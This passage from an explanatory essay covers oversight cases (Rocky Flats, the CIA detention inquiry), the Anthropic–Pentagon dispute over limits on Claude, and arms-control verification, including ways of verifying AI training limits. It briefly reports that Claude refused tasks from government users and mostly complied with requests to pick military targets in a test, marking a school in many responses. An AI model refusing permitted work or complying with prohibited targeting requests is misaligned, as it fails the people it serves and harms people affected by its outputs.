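The warrant rule's effect in ordinary years is harder to judge. By 2012 the secret court had rejected only about a dozen of more than 33,000 applications. The court may have approved whatever the government asked for, or officials may have stopped proposing wiretaps they could not justify. The second would be a large effect that the rejection count does not measure.

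### The raid on Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats was a plant near Denver where a contractor, Rockwell International, made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owned the plant and wanted the weapons, but it also supervised the plant's safety. For years the department argued that atomic energy law largely exempted it from ordinary hazardous waste rules. A court rejected this argument in 1984, in a case about a weapons plant in Tennessee. Two years later, an internal department memo called some of the waste practices at Rocky Flats "patently illegal".

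The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency suspected crimes at the plant, but a request to visit would have given its operators time to hide the evidence. Agents flew over it at night with heat-sensing cameras to look for illegal burning of waste, and obtained a search warrant. On 6 June 1989 they arrived for a meeting about a supposed threat from environmental saboteurs, then announced that they had come to search the site. More than 70 agents took part, and the search lasted almost three weeks.

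Unlike the Church Committee, these overseers could use a criminal search warrant, which does not need the consent of the agency that owns the site. The warrant let investigators collect records and samples before anyone could prepare them. Such searches are rare, partly because the FBI and the Energy Department both answer to the president, who can usually settle a dispute between them in private.

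The penalties were light. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, which was less than it had received in bonuses for running the plant. A grand jury that had heard evidence for more than two years wanted to charge individuals, including Energy Department officials. Prosecutors refused, arguing that the department's culture was mainly to blame.

The raid still had large consequences. The plant stopped making plutonium cores at the end of 1989 and never resumed. In 1992 Congress passed a law that let states fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous-waste rules. The end of the Cold War made it easier to keep the plant closed, because the United States no longer urgently needed new warheads. If the raid had happened at the height of the arms race, the government would probably have found a way to keep the plant open.

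### The inquiry into CIA detention

After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and subjected some of them to waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Justice Department lawyers had written secret opinions that the CIA's interrogation methods were legal. For several years the CIA told only a few members of Congress about these methods.

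In 2007 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate intelligence committee began to investigate, and in 2009 it voted 14 to 1 to examine the whole interrogation programme. The CIA gave the committee's staff access to about six million pages of records, but the staff had to read them in a building the agency provided, on computers it had set up.

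This arrangement led to a dispute between the committee and the CIA. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said the CIA had removed about 900 documents from the system in 2010 after making them available. The staff had also found drafts of an internal CIA review that contained some of the same criticisms they had made, and they took part of it to the Senate for safekeeping. In January 2014 the CIA searched the committee's section of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the drafts. It also asked the Justice Department to consider charges against the staff.

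Feinstein publicly accused the CIA of interfering with congressional oversight, and its director, John Brennan, denied it. That July the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. The Justice Department charged no one on either side. Later, a review board that Brennan had appointed cleared the five employees.

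The committee published a summary of its 6,700-page report in December 2014. It counted 119 detainees and found that at least 26 of them did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. It also concluded that the CIA had misled the White House, Congress and the Justice Department about how well the interrogation methods worked. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed that conclusion.

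The report came too late to stop the programme, which President Obama had ended by executive order in 2009. Its main legal result was a 2015 law that restricts every agency to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual. The law is harder to undo than Obama's order, which a later president could have cancelled without Congress.

The committee had legal access to documents and the power to publicise what it found, although it negotiated with the CIA for months over what to black out. It did not use its influence over the agency's budget to pressure it. Like the overseers in the other two cases, it depended on material that people inside the organisation had written down or passed on. Automation could remove some of these sources, because each analyst replaced by software is one fewer person who might object to an illegal order or tell a journalist about it.

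### Rules for military AI

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so the Act still covers a general-purpose model that a company also sells to the public, and it covers a military system once a civilian police force adopts it. The AI Office has no authority over how an army uses either system.

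The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. It allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

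The word "appropriate" allows very different degrees of human control. A commander might approve each target, or approve an area and a time and let the weapon choose targets within them. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Since the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although Congress has required the department to report any changes.

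International talks have produced even less. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on some general principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. But the talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a binding rule. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024 it passed one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among those against.

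Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons. But a military has to buy the most capable AI models from private companies, which can attach conditions to the sale.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans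 and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to write an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

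Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that Claude was both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them.

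Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for the designation, sent Amodei a draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

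### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March, because challenges to the two designations went to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In April, when the United States was at war with Iran, the appeals court for the DC Circuit in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

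Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case on 27 August. The case concerned a procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

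Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated its right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors also exceeded his authority, which the government conceded, according to Mondaq. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Lin lifted the restrictions that eight other agencies had imposed. But she did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude and said it could choose any supplier.

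On 25 September the DC Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under this definition, a company's motives are irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under a different law.

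The courts also emphasised different facts. Lin looked mainly at what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery, and found it could do nothing. The appeals court was concerned with what the company builds into a model beforehand. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Lin examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

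The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. The appeals judges thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. Both explanations may be partly true, since Hegseth complained about the contract and about Anthropic's "arrogance" in the same post. Whether a court accepts the official reason depends largely on how much it defers to the government.

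The appeals ruling was a partial defeat for Anthropic. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the government. The CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the definition of a supply chain risk.

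On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, in an interview relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company refused to let the Pentagon use its software to manage battles or develop weapons. The limits he described are much broader than the two in the court record.

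By then the Pentagon had found other suppliers. Michael said in June that it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic and was putting OpenAI's and Google's models on classified networks with little disruption. He had an interest in saying so, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reported a fast-tracked migration.

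### Should a supplier limit what a military does?

The first argument for letting suppliers limit how their AI is used is that the law has gaps. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Until recently they lacked the staff to study such data on everyone, but a model could combine it into a profile of almost any citizen. Congress has not decided whether to allow this. The main American restraint on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can change by itself.

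"Lawful" can also mean whatever the government's own lawyers have approved in secret. The CIA's interrogation programme had the Justice Department's written approval for years. A company that had promised to support all lawful uses of its software would have found it hard to refuse that programme, and might never have learned of the legal opinions behind it.

A supplier also knows things about its model that a customer may not. Late in 2026 the evaluation firm Vals AI asked commercial models to identify military targets in satellite photographs of an Iranian town where a school stands beside a military compound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of its responses, and OpenAI's models never did, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. This supports Amodei's claim that Claude was not ready to choose targets unsupervised.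 It is also embarrassing for Anthropic, because the model mostly complied with the requests even though the company's rules prohibit using Claude to build targeting software. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable".

The opposing argument is that voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic. Feaver's claim that elected civilians have a right to be wrong was about generals, but it applies at least as strongly to a software company. A supplier could also change its terms for commercial reasons, or under pressure from investors or a foreign government. A commander who plans around a model needs to know that it will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, made this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), warning of the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

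Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. If it did, he was right to object, because no military can wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Anthropic says its limits concerned broad categories of use and left operational decisions to the military. A fixed ban that both sides agree to in advance is much easier to defend than a supplier's right to approve individual missions.

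The Pentagon could have protected its authority by declining to buy Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued that the government needs no extraordinary powers to end a relationship with a vendor. The principle that elected officials should decide how the military fights does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for civilian work.

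His response may also influence companies outside the dispute. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic could afford to resist, and in November it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

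Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits, they would have been a weak check. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it was unlikely to detect a breach unless someone told it. It could do little in response beyond suing or ending supply, and the Pentagon could buy from its competitors. A restriction that every leading supplier insisted on would be harder to avoid. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Amodei dismissed an earlier version of OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and outsiders cannot tell how either company's limits would work in practice.

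Legislation would answer the main objection on each side, because an elected body would set the limits, and they would bind every supplier and outlast a change of defence secretary. OpenAI has said it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. But to write good rules, Congress would need to know what the military does with these models, and that information is hard to get. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relied on contract records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Members of Congress can ask the contractors directly, but Defense Daily reports that Trump has ordered contractors to notify the White House of such requests and work with it in handling them.

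## Verification: detecting what states hide

Treaty partners usually know less about a state's armed forces than its own legislature does, and they cannot subpoena documents. They depend on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement. Better verification raises p in the deterrence condition and shortens the time a state can cheat unnoticed.

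### How an inspection regime works

Inspections begin with each state declaring what it has and where it keeps it. Under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged lists of the warheads on each missile and notified each other of changes. They exchanged 19,852 notifications in the decade after signing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

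Inspectors check the list by counting. Under New START, they chose one missile at a base at short notice and counted its warheads (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors could still count them.

New START allowed each side 18 routine visits a year, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. The earlier START I treaty had allowed 28 visits, but across 70 sites instead of 35. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior American officer, as saying that each facility would get almost twice as many inspections as before. That is true only if each visit to a site with deployed weapons counts as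 two, because it covered what had taken two visits under START I. Counting each visit once, the average rose from 0.4 visits per site a year to about 0.5.

Between inspections, each side monitors the other with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. New START forbade interference with these. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, it also provided for the two sides to share telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, from up to five launches a year.

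Some treaties let a state demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of a suspected site that routine visits do not cover. Any member of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection reveals what it suspects, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing.

Someone must then decide whether the evidence shows a breach. The United States and Russia discussed disputes in a joint commission. Rose Gottemoeller, the lead American negotiator, called the commission "all-important" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, but it could not overrule either government. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a board of member states can find a country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security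 Council.

North Korea went through most of these steps in 1992 and 1993. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two places that looked like undeclared waste stores. The IAEA demanded access. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and announced that it would leave the treaty. In April 1993 the board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. As Iklé had warned, detecting the problem did not settle what would happen next.

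### What sampling can find

Inspectors rarely have time to check every item on a list, so they check a random sample. If a share f of the items is false, each item they pick is genuine with probability 1 − f, and n items are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one false item is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 2 per cent of the items on a list are false, inspectors need to check about 149 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. They need to check 29 if 10 per cent are false, and 299 if 1 per cent are. These figures assume a long list. In a store of 100 items with two false ones, checking 78 is enough, because each genuine item inspectors check raises the proportion of false items among those left.

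If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on 5 per cent of its missiles, inspectors counting the warheads on ten randomly chosen missiles a year would have had a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one violation in a year, and a 79 per cent chance over three years. The real odds would have been lower because some inspections went to bomber bases, but an official planning to cheat would still have had to take the risk seriously. Edward Warner, the defence secretary's representative in the negotiations, told senators that each side would know the other could "uncover discrepancies" (*Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

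The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every false item they sample. If they miss half of the false ones, they need twice as many samples. But no number of samples will reveal a site that the state left off the list. If every declared item is genuine and the bomb factory is somewhere else, f and P are both zero.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq used this gap in the 1980s. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at undeclared sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

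After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors there much wider powers. Iraq still tried to hide its equipment. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks driving away with enrichment machinery, and Iraqi guards fired into the air to stop the inspectors. The inspectors eventually uncovered a large programme that foreign intelligence agencies had also mostly missed.

The discovery changed how the IAEA worked in other countries. Its board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could demand to visit undeclared sites. The agency began to accept intelligence from governments and to wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium, which are very hard to clean away completely. An Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, requires states to declare more of their nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice. These reforms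 help inspectors check whether a declaration is complete as well as accurate. But the protocol is voluntary, and a state that is hiding nuclear work has more reason than others to refuse it.

### Why states limit inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspectors. In the paper's model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. The second state can attack, impose sanctions or build up its own forces, or it can offer a reward for restraint and monitor compliance.

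Let λ be the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in any one period, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. G is what the cheater gains from new weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and c is the cost of trying. As before, δ is the weight of the next period. The state will not cheat secretly if

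δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − c.

The left side is the reward the state expects to lose, either because monitors catch it or because it succeeds and reveals its weapons. The right side is its expected profit from trying to arm. Others must watch a state more closely if it can arm faster. Suppose S is 4, G is 10, c is 0.2 and δ is 0.95. If the effort has a 10 per cent chance of success each period, monitoring must expose it with a probability of about 11 per cent. The required probability rises to 31 per cent if the chance of success is 20 per cent, and to 57 per cent if it is 30 per cent.

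Inspectors can usually verify that a state is complying if it gives them enough access. But they may also learn where its defences are weak, which gives rivals more reason to attack or out-arm it. An agreement therefore has to allow enough access to prove compliance without making the inspected state too vulnerable, and sometimes no level of access does both.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections gave away no military secrets, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, neither side would be worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming. The earlier finding that patience cannot sustain a limit if cheating wins a decisive lead rests on a different assumption. It allowed for a period of hidden cheating, whereas Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can arm only a little before the other side can react. A technology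 that produced a decisive lead in a single jump would break their assumption.

### Two states that gave up their weapons

Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq after 1991. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. His Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded his life, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved that office, his palaces or similar sites. In captured recordings, his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

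Coe and Vaynman go beyond the evidence when they conclude that without this problem there would have been no war in 2003. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the United States had made Saddam's removal official policy in 1998, so it might have invaded even if Iraq had cooperated. They make a better case for the narrower point that Saddam's obstruction was poor evidence that he still had weapons.

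South Africa convinced inspectors that its nuclear weapons were gone. It had secretly built six bombs and begun a seventh before President F. W. de Klerk closed the programme. It dismantled the bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and did not disclose them until March 1993. To check whether it had kept any bomb-grade uranium, IAEA inspectors used years of operating records from its enrichment plant to estimate how much the plant could have made, then compared the estimate with South Africa's declaration. Officials let them visit other sites on request and talk to former staff. The inspectors found the figures consistent, although no such calculation can account for every kilogram.

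By then, South Africa had little to lose from openness. It no longer wanted the bombs, the wars on its borders were ending, and no foreign power was using inspectors to plan a coup. It also had the plant's records, even though it had destroyed most of its bomb designs. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, so it had trouble proving its claims even when they were true. A state that may one day want others to believe it has disarmed should keep its production records.

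### Weapons that outsiders can count

A state can avoid the risks of inspection by agreeing only to limits that others can check from outside. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited large warships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its construction. These sources could miss small breaches of the limits, such as Japan's oversized cruiser, but the British Admiralty thought it would notice large ones.

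Conscripts and civilian aircraft factories were harder to monitor, because a country could quickly turn them to military use. Allied inspectors had managed to monitor them in defeated Germany, and France wanted inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused, mainly to hide its military weakness from France. It feared that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", in the words of the First Lord of the Admiralty, and lead France to doubt its promise of help against Germany.

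In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missile forces and let inspectors check. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and the talks failed. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles, with no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better spy satellites. Another explanation is that Soviet missiles had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By 1971 it kept most long-range missiles in underground silos, and its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The satellites improved at about the same time as the missiles became easier to recognise, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

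Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure shows that the cases are important, but not how much of the spending an agreement could have prevented, since governments also armed because they wanted superiority or faced pressure at home.

### Missile inspections from 1987 to 2026

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles carried on mobile launchers, which were hard to track by satellite. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union objected, and American officials also came to dislike the idea, because Soviet inspectors could have used such inspections to look at American stealth technology.

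The negotiators then found a narrower method, in which each side could station inspectors at one of the other's missile factories. A sensor at the Soviet plant would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also reconsidered their generals' objections and concluded that the military mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence, which inspectors could expose without weakening the country's defences.

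By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Without inspectors, Washington had to rely on secret intelligence that it could not fully share. But inspectors might have missed the new missile anyway, because the treaty let them visit only specified sites.

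New START followed a similar course. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and asked why Russia should let Americans inspect such places. His complaint closely matches Coe and Vaynman's theory, but Russia was also using the treaty as leverage by refusing to return unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

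Both countries then stopped exchanging data, which left national technical means, such as satellites. With these, the State Department could judge that Russia had not gone far over the limits, but it could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads slightly in 2024. Satellites can count launchers and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone.

The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification, but President Trump did not take up the offer. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that in November the leaders of Russia, China and the United States agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). That general aim includes no numerical limit to verify.

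A researcher at the Federation of American Scientists and Igor Morić of Princeton have proposed that the nuclear powers monitor each other with government and commercial satellites instead of inspectors. Satellites could monitor launchers and bombers, but they would be less able to detect extra warheads loaded onto existing missiles and bombers, which is the quickest way to expand an arsenal. The federation estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded as many warheads as it could, although it considers this highly unlikely.

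### Technologies with civilian uses

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, yet states have limited some dual-use technologies. Political scientists argue that their chances of doing so depend partly on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship has guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while a military drone can look like a commercial one. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike.

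Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about the host country's tanks or aircraft. But a visit to a drone factory reveals more, because inspectors might see parts and methods that the host also uses in many other products.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships, tanks and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
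| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

West Germany's reaction to the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why states could accept nuclear inspections. In 1967 its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they raised no fears that inspections would threaten their conventional forces, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

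Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle, which the United States insisted was civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that attempting to do so would require inspections that exposed sensitive military information. These problems were real, but raising them also suited the administration because it wanted to develop anti-satellite weapons.

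Chemical weapons fit the scheme less well. Chemical plants are common and can make both pesticides and poison gas, yet the 1993 convention banning chemical weapons allows inspectors into private factories. One explanation is that chemical weapons had only a minor role in most armies, so inspections posed little risk to other military secrets. The case also suggests that a state's potential military losses matter more than how widely its economy uses the technology. AI looks harder to inspect on both counts, since armed forces and businesses are adopting it for many purposes and often use the same models.

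### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, so it had little more to give up. The Soviet Union signed, then greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine producer.

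In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the question stayed open for more than a decade. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

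Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that biological weapons would be hard to control, because a laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon can look much like one that grows it for a vaccine, and satellite images don't show the difference. States still signed a ban, but one party cheated on a huge scale. The enforcement school would predict this, since the ban was demanding and nobody enforced it. It took an insider to expose the programme. Most of Iraq's germ weapons also stayed hidden until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995.

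Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's facilities, but the visits ended within a few years and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for all the convention's members, saying that inspections would endanger commercial and biodefence secrets and still fail to catch cheats.

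### Political upheaval and arms control

Technology alone cannot explain when rivals reach an agreement, since the missiles that the 1987 INF Treaty banned were just as hard to track in 1983. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in one country can create an opening for agreement, because its rivals become less sure of what it will do. She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713.

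Upheaval can lead states to agree to monitoring in two ways. Friendly states that relied on an informal understanding may write it down and add some light reporting, in case one of them changes its policy. Rivals that expected each other to cheat may decide that a deal is now worth the risk, but only with intrusive inspections.

Suppose a state gains 3 from an agreement if its rival is honest and loses only 1 if the rival cheats, because inspectors catch the cheating early. If the state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is honest, it expects to lose 0.6. If a new leader takes over and the chance rises to 40 per cent, it expects to gain 0.6, even though it still thinks cheating more likely than not. Without inspectors, it might lose 5 if the rival cheated, so it would still expect a loss at 40 per cent.

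Vaynman suggests that doubts on both sides probably helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach the INF Treaty in December 1987. At a meeting with President Reagan that September, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

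Vaynman (2014) tested the idea in a doctoral dissertation with the same title as the book, *Enemies in Agreement*, using agreements from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other causes. But governments change far more often than rivals sign arms treaties, so most upheavals lead to no agreement.

South Africa and Russia also disclosed their weapons programmes after new leaders took office. De Klerk opened South Africa's nuclear sites to inspectors. Yeltsin admitted to Russia's biological weapons programme and ordered it to stop, but the military kept foreign inspectors out of its laboratories.

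## Verifying limits on AI development

No treaty yet limits how states train AI models, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check one that did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would need to establish four things:

- The state's chips did the work it declared.
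- That work followed the rules, such as a rule that a model must pass a safety test before release.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work in secret.
- The state has no undeclared data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If they would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of undeclared data centres, the state will build an undeclared data centre and face a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

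In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that states with ample resources will try to deceive inspectors. Such a state could build underground, control its press and spend billions on chips, so methods that work against a company may fail against it.

### The size of a violation

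Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, and a state wants to complete such a run in 100 days. That is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs about 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second. A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 per cent of its capacity, delivers 4 × 10^14. The state therefore needs

(1.16 × 10^19) / (4 × 10^14) ≈ 29,000 chips.

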